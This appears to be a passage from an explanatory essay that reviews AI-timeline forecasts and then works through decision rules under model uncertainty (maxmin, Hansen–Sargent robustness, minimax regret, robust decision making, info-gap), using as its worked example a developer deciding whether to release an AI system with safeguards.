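S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents a and c set how much extra labour and computing power help. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. As software and computing power improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

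Kwa also left out accelerating time horizons, to be conservative. The median date at which AI can do 99% of AI research and development is still 2032.

For the sensitivity analysis, Kwa set one parameter at a time and drew the others at random from their ranges. This is better than holding the others at their best guesses, because each result averages over many combinations. The two parameters that mattered most were β and how much AI must improve to raise the automated share of research from 50% to 73%. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moved the median only to 2034. The median reached 2036 only when the required improvement was more than 37-fold. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 would require high values of both parameters.

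That combination is more likely if the two parameters tend to be high together. Kwa sampled them independently, but if AI research is harder than people think, improvements might be both harder to find and less useful for automating the remaining research. Late dates would then be more likely than the model implies. Testing the model against past data can't settle this, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

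Kwa found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions were "fairly robust to simplifications". The comparison shows that an early date doesn't require accelerating time horizons. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa's parameter ranges were educated guesses based partly on other timelines models, and the projection of computing power after 2030 approximated the AI Futures Model's. Kwa also argued that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Those exceptions cover much of what a sceptic would dispute, including whether computing power and research staff will keep growing as the model assumes.

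### Three anchors

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts twice in the following months. Its main milestone was now the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by a new AI system, Claude Opus 4.6.

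By August, the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. They added two other ways to estimate how much further AI must improve to reach that milestone. One used the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

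In a simple version of the uplift method, the forecaster subtracts one from the uplift, so that zero means no help from AI, and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Lowering the current uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a rough lower bound, more than doubles the wait, to 44 months. Measuring how much AI helps engineers today more accurately would therefore improve this forecast more than defining the goal better.

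Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors independently gave almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same person had chosen the parameters for all three anchors, and they fed into the same model of how software, labour and computing power produce progress. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

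Agreement between forecasts is much weaker evidence when they share errors. If three forecasts each typically miss by two years and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average misses by about 1.9 years, hardly better than a single forecast. The 90% reduction that Models A, B and C all assume is a more extreme case, because their agreement on it provides no evidence that the figure is right.

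The group also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, which is closer to the kind of check Box recommended. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check uses real outcomes, but it assumes the rest of the scenario will unfold in the predicted order and the ratio will stay the same.

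### Allowing for unknown errors

The forecasters didn't fully trust their own model. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the three, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had also adjusted the AI 2027 model's forecast, choosing a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

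Halstead's adjustment has the same form as the correction for unsound arguments that Ord and colleagues proposed. A forecaster would get the same result by assuming a 20% chance that the model is unsound and, if it is, a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Halstead did not give these figures, and other combinations would also work. But writing the adjustment this way shows that it assumes an Automated Coder will probably arrive later than the model suggests if the model is wrong.

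After 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, four METR researchers reported on November 5 that it was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which forecast the fastest progress, had in August given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

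All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030.

To update the model, the group kept its existing parameter ranges and selected only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. This calculation is reasonable if the model's structure is right, but the model had just given a very low probability to what happened. Bailey and Box would not have used the model for estimates until they had found out why. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried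 several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These don't rely on the full model, so their agreement is stronger evidence, though several use data from the same company.

Outsiders can't fully check those data. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

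Part of the dispute is about what caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced systems trained to reason at length. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same improvement arriving later. If so, it could be a one-time increase in speed, whereas the forecasters expect AI to keep making AI research faster. Both explanations fit a doubling but lead to very different forecasts. As with titotal's two curves, varying the parameters of one explanation gives no evidence about the other.

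Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence bears only on AI research, while the AI Futures Model also assumes that a superhuman AI researcher can then build systems that match top experts at almost everything. Collecting data in fields outside AI research might slow that second step considerably. A developer whose threat model involves biology, for example, needs to know how long the step would take, and can't infer that from faster progress at Anthropic.

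The forecasts may also share a measurement problem. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they overstate how well AI does real work. Naam reports that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend. If that gap is general, forecasts that rely on the same benchmarks will tend to be wrong in the same direction and could still agree with one another.

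## Worst-case choice and the fear of misspecification

Threat models can share errors too, and a developer worried about this may not want to base its decision on an average of them. It could instead choose the option that does least badly if the most alarming model is right.

Under the maxmin rule, the developer calculates each option's expected utility under every model and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. The lowest figure is −40 for immediate release, 3 for release with safeguards and 0 for holding back, so the developer would choose release with safeguards. Abraham Wald introduced this kind of rule into statistics, and Gilboa and Schmeidler gave economists their version in 1989.

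Maxmin also explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because in each pair people turn down the bet with the lower worst case. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, and a bet on "red or yellow" might win only a third of the time.

The developer needs no weights to apply the rule, which avoids the problem with equal weights. Splitting Model A into two near-copies doesn't affect the choice, because the lowest figures stay the same. But even strong evidence against Model C has no effect as long as the model stays on the list. With 99% of the weight on A and 1% on C, immediate release has an expected utility of 8.5 and release with safeguards 7.9, yet a developer using maxmin still chooses safeguards.

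### What maxmin takes on trust

Maxmin treats every model on the list alike and, as Formenti points out, excludes all others. Release with safeguards is guaranteed to be worth at least 3 only if one of A, B and C is right. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 20%, it is worth −12.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make this point precise. In their framework, someone who always follows the models when they all rank one option at least as high as another must be using maxmin. They call this attitude neutrality towards misspecification. The developer's three models all rank releasing the system with safeguards above holding it back, by 7.9, 7 and 3. A developer that uses maxmin therefore cannot prefer holding the system back, however unreliable it thinks the models are. Maxmin deals with ambiguity, but a developer that fears all its models are wrong needs something more.

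### A price on departing from the models

Hansen and Sargent proposed a criterion that allows for this fear, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later derived it from axioms. It begins with structured models, which someone has built for stated reasons. Around them lie unstructured models, distributions that nobody has argued for and that serve only to represent how the structured ones might be wrong. Model C, with its 5% chance of a catastrophe and safeguards that cut this to 0.5%, is structured. A distribution like Model C's in which the risk with safeguards is 1.2% is unstructured. The criterion gives an option f the value:

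V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

Q is the set of structured models, and p can be any distribution. E_p[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if p is correct. R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the feared distribution p in the place of the true distribution. The inner minimum measures the distance from p to the nearest structured model, so the penalty is zero if p is itself structured and grows as p moves away from Q. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty per unit of distance. When λ is low, distant distributions incur little penalty and can lower the option's value, so a low λ represents a great fear of misspecification.

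The formula can be read as a game against an opponent who wants the developer to do badly but incurs a penalty for every departure from the models. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, quotes Hansen and others, who explain that the opponent's malevolence is a tool for finding out how fragile a decision is.

Suppose λ is 1,133 and the developer is considering release with safeguards. If the opponent stays with Model C, the value is 3. Raising the risk from 0.5% to 0.8% lowers the expected utility to 0 but adds a penalty of 0.9, for a total of 0.9. Raising it to 2% lowers the expected utility to −12 but adds a penalty of 14.5, for a total of 2.5. The opponent does best at 1.2%, where the expected utility is −4 and the penalty is 4, for a total of 0, which makes release with safeguards worth the same as holding back.

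Nobody has to search for this minimum by trial and error. Hansen and Sargent show that the worst distribution multiplies each outcome's probability under the structured model by e^(−u/λ), where u is the outcome's utility, and rescales the results to add up to one. A catastrophe costs 1,000, so its odds go up by a factor of e^(1,000/λ). Substituting this back into the criterion gives, for each structured model, a value of:

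−λ ln E[e^(−u/λ)]

The criterion takes the lowest of these values across the structured models. For both kinds of release, the lowest comes from Model C.

| λ | Worst-case risk with safeguards | Release now | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.5% | −40 | 3 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | −53.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1,133 | 1.2% | −67.6 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | −72.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
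| 500 | 3.6% | −128.6 | −7.7 | 0 |

When λ is infinite, the penalty for any departure from the structured models is infinite, so the opponent can only choose among A, B and C. The first row therefore gives the maxmin result. As λ approaches zero, each option's value approaches that of its worst possible outcome, which is −992 for release with safeguards.

The choice switches from safeguards to holding back at a λ of about 1,133. A developer that believed the risk with safeguards was above 0.8% would hold back on expected utility alone. Under the criterion, the feared risk has to reach 1.2% before holding back is recommended, because that risk's distance from Model C counts in favour of safeguards.

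### What the developer can defend and what it must choose

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the decision-maker two preferences. The first covers the rankings the decision-maker could defend to others, and it is often incomplete. The second governs what the decision-maker does, and it has to be complete because the decision-maker must eventually choose.

An option defensibly beats another only if it has the higher value under every structured model, after the allowance for misspecification. With λ at 2,000, release with safeguards is worth 7.9, 6.7 and 1.5 under Models A, B and C, so it defensibly beats holding back. It does not defensibly beat immediate release, because immediate release is worth 8.7 under Model A. With λ at 1,000, release with safeguards is worth 7.8, 6.3 and −0.6, so the developer can no longer defend ranking it above holding back.

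Two axioms connect the preferences. Consistency requires the decision-maker to act on any ranking it can defend. Caution requires it to choose a sure thing over an uncertain option unless it can defend the uncertain one. Other axioms tie the rankings to the structured models; for example, a defensible ranking must stay defensible when a model is removed from the list. The paper also weakens the independence axiom of standard theory, because a stronger version would force the decision-maker back to maxmin. Together, the axioms imply a worst-case criterion of this form, with some measure of distance in place of λ times relative entropy.

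The developer's choice depends mostly on caution. At a λ of 1,000, safeguards are much better than holding back under two of the three models and worse by 0.6 under the third, yet caution makes the developer hold back. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also examine what happens without the caution axiom. The developer can then combine the three values in other ways, such as a weighted average. With equal weights and a λ of 1,000, safeguards are worth 4.5, and they remain the best option until λ falls to about 430.

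If every model is wrong, a model's weight can't be the probability that the model is correct. The paper instead interprets the weight as the decision-maker's confidence that the model is the closest to the truth. It also describes an intermediate criterion with a separate setting for distrust of the weights. This criterion approaches the cautious one as distrust grows without limit, and the weighted average as distrust falls to zero. A developer can therefore fear that its models are wrong without also assuming that the most alarming model is the best of them.

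### Who sets lambda?

A developer that wants to release with safeguards can choose a λ of 2,000, and a critic who wants it to hold back can choose 500. The effect of a given λ also depends on how distance between models is measured. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss another measure, the Gini index. Under this measure, provided λ is not too small, the value of an option under each model is its expected utility minus the variance of its utility divided by 2λ. The developer then switches to holding back when λ falls to about 829.

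Watching how people behave doesn't settle the matter. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on asset prices, describes the economist Thomas Tallarini's attempt to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. His explanation worked only if investors were extremely risk-averse, with a coefficient of about 50 or 75 depending on the model of economic growth. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such values in how people buy insurance or diversify their investments. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent later showed that modest doubts about the model would lead to the same choices as extreme risk aversion. Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, shows more generally that behaviour cannot reveal both a person's starting model and their preferences, including their fear of misspecification. A developer that holds back might have a low λ or just a more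 pessimistic Model C.

The best-developed answer is to fear only errors that the available data could not have exposed. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, imagine a statistician who must decide from a limited record whether the data came from the decision-maker's model or from the worst-case distribution. The statistician could wrongly reject the model or wrongly accept it. Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, defines the detection-error probability as the average of the chances of these two mistakes. It is 50% if the data cannot distinguish the two distributions and falls towards zero as informative data accumulate. The decision-maker picks an error probability that seems reasonable and finds the λ that produces it. Hansen, Sargent and Wang, in *Robust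 Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, use the method to limit how much fear of misspecification they can attribute to the people in their model.

The developer must distinguish a 0.5% risk with safeguards from the 1.2% risk at which it would hold back. After ten releases with safeguards, a statistician would confuse the two about 47% of the time, barely better than guessing. This falls to about 35% after 100 releases and 11% after 1,000. Suppose the developer decides to guard against any risk that the statistician would confuse with Model C's at least 20% of the time. With ten releases on record, it would have to guard against risks of up to about 10% even with safeguards, which corresponds to a λ of about 320, so it would hold back. It would need a record of roughly 450 releases before it could release with safeguards under this rule.

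The method makes λ easier to argue about, because people can have a view on how good a statistician's evidence should be. But choosing 20% is still a judgement. The method also suits economics better than catastrophes. QuantEcon's lecture uses 235 quarters of data, which is enough to rule out many alternative models. A developer with almost no data on catastrophes can rule out very little, so the method permits an almost unlimited fear of misspecification. It would be more useful for the parts of a threat model that generate plenty of data, such as the number of attempts at misuse.

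### Who may add a model?

If somebody adds a Model D with a 20% chance of a catastrophe, the worst case for release with safeguards becomes −12 and maxmin recommends holding back. Any other model with a chance above 8% would have the same effect, so anyone who can add to the list can stop the release. Someone who can delete models has a similar influence in favour of release. Without Model C, for example, the λ at which the developer holds back falls from 1,133 to about 300.

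The distinction between structured and unstructured models is a partial defence. If Model D, in which the risk with safeguards is 2%, is unstructured, the imaginary opponent incurs a penalty of 25.7 for choosing its distribution at a λ of 2,000. The total is then 13.7, well above the 1.5 that the opponent can already achieve, so Model D has no effect on the decision. Admitting it as a structured model removes the penalty. The developer should therefore require the same kind of support for Model D as for the other models, such as a described route to harm and evidence for each step.

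This defence is only as good as the standard for admitting models, and the criterion does not supply one. The skeptics and the concerned group in the forecasting study would probably disagree about whether to admit a 20% model. Such disputes matter less to the choice under a weighted average. With equal weights on all four models and no fear of misspecification, release with safeguards is still worth 1.5, so adding Model D would not change the choice. However, the developer would have to defend the weights again.

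### Outcomes that the models rule out

Relative entropy is infinite if p gives some probability to an outcome to which the structured model assigns zero probability, so the imaginary opponent will never choose such a p, however low λ is. The criterion thus protects the developer against wrong probabilities but not against missing possibilities, which cause many of the worst surprises. If every structured model assigned zero probability to the safeguards failing, lowering λ would never bring the value of releasing with them below 8.

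At very small probabilities, the criterion can instead be extremely cautious. Suppose safeguards eliminate the ordinary catastrophe but leave a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster ten times as bad. The expected utility of release is about 7. With λ at 1,133, the criterion multiplies the odds of this disaster by about 6,800, which raises its worst-case probability to 41% and lowers the value of release to −580. If the disaster had a probability of zero, it would have no effect. Because the multiplier grows exponentially with the loss, a λ that seems moderate for one decision may give absurd results for another with higher stakes.

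Christensen describes a variant that avoids this explosion. The decision-maker considers every distribution within a fixed distance of the model and uses the worst one, instead of penalising distance. If the developer sets the limit at 0.0035, the distance between Model C's 0.5% and the feared 1.2%, the worst-case probability of the larger disaster is about 0.18% and the value of release is about −10. The developer still holds back, but because of a risk that a reasonable person might consider plausible. The two versions can lead to the same behaviour in a given problem, although they rank plans differently.

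Neither version can account for an outcome that has zero probability under every structured model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace this restriction to the axiom that the decision-maker must be indifferent between two options if they are certain to turn out the same under every structured model. Dropping the axiom allows distance measures that assign a finite penalty to outcomes the models exclude. Someone must still describe the missing outcome and give it a utility before the calculation can include it. The developer therefore needs protection against unforeseen dangers that works without a description of them.

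### Holding back is not a sure thing

The table values holding back at exactly 0 in every row, which assumes that no rival releases a similar system in the meantime. When an analyst describes an option with a single number, the worst-case criterion has no worse outcome to consider. So the less the analyst says about an option, the safer it looks, and the criterion favors it for that reason.

Suppose that if the developer holds back, there is a 5% chance that a rival will release a similar system without safeguards, and that the rival would otherwise stay out of the market. Under Model C, holding back then carries a 0.25% risk of catastrophe. With λ at 1,000, holding back is worth −4.3 and release with safeguards is worth −0.6, so the developer should release with safeguards. This is now the best option until λ falls below about 500.

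The fault here is in the list of outcomes, and applying the criterion evenly can correct it. The list should include what could go wrong under each option, including the harm from medicines or defences that arrive late because a useful system was withheld. But developers can abuse this correction. One that wants to release can always claim that a less careful rival is close behind, and that claim needs evidence as much as Model D does.

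Formenti's work on games gives a reason why such evidence may be hard to get. Formenti applies the 2025 criterion to players who repeatedly meet rivals, see only part of what the rivals do, and know that their own models of them may be wrong. Behaviour can settle into a pattern in which players never see anything that contradicts their false models. For example, if every developer believes that its rivals would rush out unsafe systems as soon as it held back, none will hold back and none will find out whether the belief is true. Formenti proves that giving players more information about one another narrows the range of such patterns, which is an argument for letting developers verify one another's plans.

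### Plans that fall apart

A person who chooses by the worst case may make a plan and later refuse to carry it out. Suppose someone using maxmin bets on "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn, and an assistant then looks at the drawn ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The bet now wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls, while the chance of red is at least one third. The person would now like to switch to "red or yellow", the bet they turned down. Yet if they had planned for this announcement, they would have chosen to keep their original bet.

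A developer could reverse itself in the same way between the start of a test programme and its end. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues deliberately set the problem aside by having the investor in their main example commit to a complete plan at the outset. Christensen sets out another approach, in which the decision-maker has one structured model and works backwards from the future. If V is the value from a given date onwards and U is the utility at that date, then:

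V(today) = U(today) − βλ ln E[e^(−V(tomorrow)/λ)]

β is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Each day's decision already takes into account how the person will choose the next day, so no announcement leads to a change of plan. With several structured models the difficulty can return, because new evidence may change which model is the worst. A developer can limit the damage by publishing in advance what test results would lead it to release or hold back, though it then has to keep to this when the results come in.

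### Learning how much to fear

The worst-case criterion does not specify how λ should change as evidence arrives. In Anderson and colleagues' work, the decision-maker does not try to improve the model, because distinguishing it from the feared alternatives would take too long to be worthwhile. *Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty* (2017) notes that classical robust control also never narrows its range of possible models, and proposes a method that narrows the range as observations arrive. This helps with ambiguity, but a learner can still settle on a single model that is wrong.

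Lanzani makes the fear of misspecification depend on evidence. The learner updates the weights on the structured models by Bayes' rule and also measures how poorly the best of them fits the record. This average misfit is the logarithm of the ratio of the record's probability under the best-fitting alternative to its probability under the best structured model, divided by the number of observations. Fear is proportional to the misfit, so in the terms used here λ is a constant c divided by the misfit. If the structured models explain the past well, λ rises and the learner behaves more like an ordinary Bayesian.

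Lanzani's example of why a learner might want this resembles the earlier coin bet. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 90% and 40%. The learner can bet 1 unit on either side at even odds or stay out. A Bayesian comes to trust the 40% model, bets on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the average misfit of the 40% model settles at about 0.081. If c is below 0.2, this makes the learner's λ low enough that staying out is the best choice.

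Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable c gives the learner two guarantees. In the long run, its average payoff will be nearly as high as the amount some option secures whatever happens, and if its models are almost right, it will do nearly as well as the best option. Bayesians who never doubt their models lack the first guarantee, as the coin shows, while people who always use maxmin can earn less than they could have even when their models are right. The learner's long-run behavior also depends on how quickly it loses trust in its models. A very forgiving learner with wrong models ends up acting like a Bayesian, and one that overreacts to small failures ends up preparing for the worst outcome its models allow.

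Behaviour may also never settle. Lanzani's main example is a central bank that alternates between cautious and aggressive policies. The cautious policy produces few surprises, so the bank's fear of misspecification fades and it becomes more aggressive. Its models then fail, the fear returns, and it becomes cautious again. *Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) points out that such cycles damage a bank's credibility. The paper adds a preference for simple worst cases, which concentrate probability on a few outcomes. If the preference is strong enough, a learner with one safe and one risky option stops cycling and settles on one of them. The change favours the safe option in the paper's examples and can raise long-run payoffs.

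However, simplicity is a questionable guide to danger. Fudenberg and Mudekereza acknowledge that it makes an investment seem more fragile if its losses fall in a few obvious scenarios than if the same distribution of losses is spread over many. A developer with this preference might guard against one vivid kind of attack and neglect a combination of smaller failures that would do as much harm.

The cycle should worry an AI developer more than it should worry a central bank. A run of uneventful releases with safeguards would reduce the developer's fear of misspecification and tempt it to release the next system without them. If its model of the risk is wrong, that release could be catastrophic. Lanzani's guarantees don't cover this case because they require the same model to fit best whichever option the learner takes, which may not hold for releases with and without safeguards. The developer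 should let its fear fade only for the kind of release it has tried.

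## Regret, satisficing and choice across many scenarios

A developer that holds back a safe system loses the benefit of releasing it. Maxmin doesn't count this loss because it ranks options only by their lowest value, and holding back is worth 0 under every model. Savage proposed the minimax regret rule, which counts missed benefits as well as harm. An option's regret under a given model is the value of the best option under that model minus the option's own value. A developer following the rule chooses the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

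| Option | Regret under Model A | Regret under Model B | Regret under Model C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 7 | 43 | 43 |
| Release with safeguards | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Hold back | 9 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Minimax regret recommends release with safeguards, which is never more than 1.1 worse than the best option. Maxmin gives the same advice here, but a developer using it would hold back if an added model put the chance of catastrophe above 8%. Under minimax regret, the chance would have to be above 17%, because only then could release with safeguards fall short of the best option by more than 9, the amount that holding back might forgo. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the climate and the economy, also describes maxmin as often too conservative.

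Climate researchers use minimax regret when they have several rival models and no agreed probabilities for them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers within each model, but not across models with different structures. It then seeks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, and concludes that allowing for wrong models favours faster cuts in emissions.

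### A reckless option changes the choice

Suppose the developer accepts Model D, with its 20% chance of a catastrophe. The largest regret is now 12 for release with safeguards and still 9 for holding back, so under the rule the developer should hold back. Then an engineer points out that the company could release a more powerful version of the system, which would raise the benefit from 10 to 15 but double the danger.

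| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 190 | 190 |
| Release with safeguards | 12 | 12 |
| Hold back | 9 | 13 |
| Release the more powerful version | not available | 385 |

Nobody would choose the more powerful version, but because it is worth 13 under Model A, holding back now forgoes 13 instead of 9. The rule therefore selects release with safeguards, even though the developer has learned nothing about the danger of the system it meant to release.

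Neither expected utility nor maxmin can produce this reversal, because both value each option without reference to the others. Under minimax regret, whoever lists the options can influence the choice, much as whoever adds Model D can under maxmin. A developer that wanted to release could exploit this by listing a few reckless plans it did not intend to carry out.

### Running the analysis backward

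A table of regrets is manageable with three models, but a real policy may depend on dozens of uncertain numbers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) for such cases. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people can list possible futures but cannot agree on their probabilities. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

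Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe robust decision making (RDM) as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan, instead of predicting the future and then choosing a plan to suit it. They use a computer model to see how the plan performs under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for what the cases where it fails have in common, revise the plan, and test it again.

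The developer can do this on a small scale by combining each of Models A, B and C with safeguards that remove either 90% or 50% of the danger. This makes six futures, and the plan fails in any future where its value is below 0. Release with safeguards fails only when the risk is 5% and the safeguards remove only 50% of the danger. The developer therefore considers adding a second layer of safeguards, which costs 2 and removes 80% of the remaining danger.

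| Future | Original plan | Plan with a second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, strong safeguards | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Model A, weak safeguards | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Model B, strong safeguards | 7 | 5.8 |
| Model B, weak safeguards | 3 | 5 |
| Model C, strong safeguards | 3 | 5 |
| Model C, weak safeguards | −17 | 1 |

The revised plan gives up at most about 2 in the safer futures and no longer fails in the worst one. But it relies on a new assumption, that the second layer still works when the first is weakened, so the developer should repeat the test. In this second round, the developer would find that the revised plan is worth −19 under Model C if whatever weakens the first layer also disables the second.

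RAND used the method in 2007 to help a water agency in Southern California review its long-term plan. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. High costs came from a combination of less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than expected. The agency chose a revised plan, with regular reviews and extra investment in recycling and storage, that failed in only 25 of the futures. Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with winning support even from people who doubted climate change, although this is RAND's account of its own work.

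Another of their examples shows how much can depend on one hidden assumption. When the US Congress debated in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government bodies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other assumptions, and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any share above zero.

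### Carrots and sticks

Robalino and Lempert's *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (2000) is an early example of the whole procedure. They asked whether governments should fight climate change with a carbon tax alone or also subsidise low-emission technology. In standard economic theory, the tax is enough unless early users of a technology benefit others, for example by bringing down its price or showing that it works. Nobody knew how large these benefits would be.

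The researchers simulated a population of producers that choose among energy technologies. The producers differ in their preferences and aversion to risk, and they learn about a new technology by asking others who have used it. A search program found 1,611 combinations of model settings that reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995 without letting new technologies spread implausibly fast. But the projections of yearly carbon emissions a century later from these combinations ranged from about 1 billion tons to over 30 billion.

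Testing every policy in every possible future would have taken too long, and people could not have made sense of the results. Robalino and Lempert therefore used statistics to find the four assumptions that most affected the spread of low-emission technology, and added a fifth for the damage from climate change. They varied these five together while holding the rest at their averages. In each case they calculated a policy's regret, measured in lost economic output between 1995 and 2045.

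The tax alone did best in scenarios where producers had similar preferences, learned little from one another and saw little fall in prices. In other scenarios, combining the tax with a subsidy usually did better, and a subsidy alone was never a good policy. The researchers then calculated how likely someone would have to think it is that the benefits to others are important before they would prefer the combination. This switching point was a probability of about one third.

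Finally, the researchers searched about 5,000 further combinations of assumptions for exceptions. The tax alone also did better if producers learned nothing from one another, if they learned little and had identical preferences, or if energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some other cases, the simulations varied too much by chance to show which policy was better. This search gives good reason to trust the result more than if the researchers had varied only five assumptions.

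But all 1,611 combinations are settings of the same model. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert had made climate damage depend on each year's emissions instead of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, and the results were less favourable to the combined policy. Trying more settings would not have revealed the effect of that choice. Robalino and Lempert also call their models and data very crude, and say they could not tie their account of learning to any real data. RDM therefore explores a model thoroughly, but it protects against misspecification only as far as the analysts also vary the model's structure.

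### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also starts from a plan and looks for the point at which it fails. The decision-maker needs a best estimate and a required level of performance, and then asks how wrong the estimate could be before an option might miss that level. If the estimate is Model B's 1% and r is the required value, an option's robustness is:

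h = the largest multiple for which the option is worth at least r at every risk up to h × 1%

Among the available options, the decision-maker chooses the one with the largest h.

| Required value | Release now | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0 | Tolerates no rise in risk | Tolerates up to 8 times the risk | Always passes |
| At least 5 | Fails at Model B's 1% | Tolerates up to 3 times the risk | Never passes |

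If the developer requires a value of at least 0, holding back is the most robust option, since its value does not depend on the risk. If it requires at least 5, release with safeguards is the only option that meets the requirement. The recommendation switches from holding back to release with safeguards as soon as the requirement rises above 0, even by a tiny amount. The method avoids probabilities, but the answer depends on the required value, so the developer must be able to defend that value.

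Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, argues in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that it is a simple case of Wald's maximin (called maxmin here) and that it is local, because it searches outward from the best estimate until it meets the first failure. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) adds that such a method suits small errors around an estimate and is unsuitable when the estimate may be wildly wrong.

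In the developer's table this does little harm, because a higher risk always makes a release worse. It matters when a plan can fail at one level of risk and succeed at a higher one. Suppose a plan to release with better monitoring fails only if the risk is between 2% and 3%, because the developer would notice any higher risk in time to prevent harm. Starting from an estimate of 1%, info-gap theory gives this plan a robustness of 2 and release with safeguards a robustness of 8, even though release with safeguards fails at every risk from 8% to 100%. This ranking is badly misleading unless the 1% estimate is roughly right.

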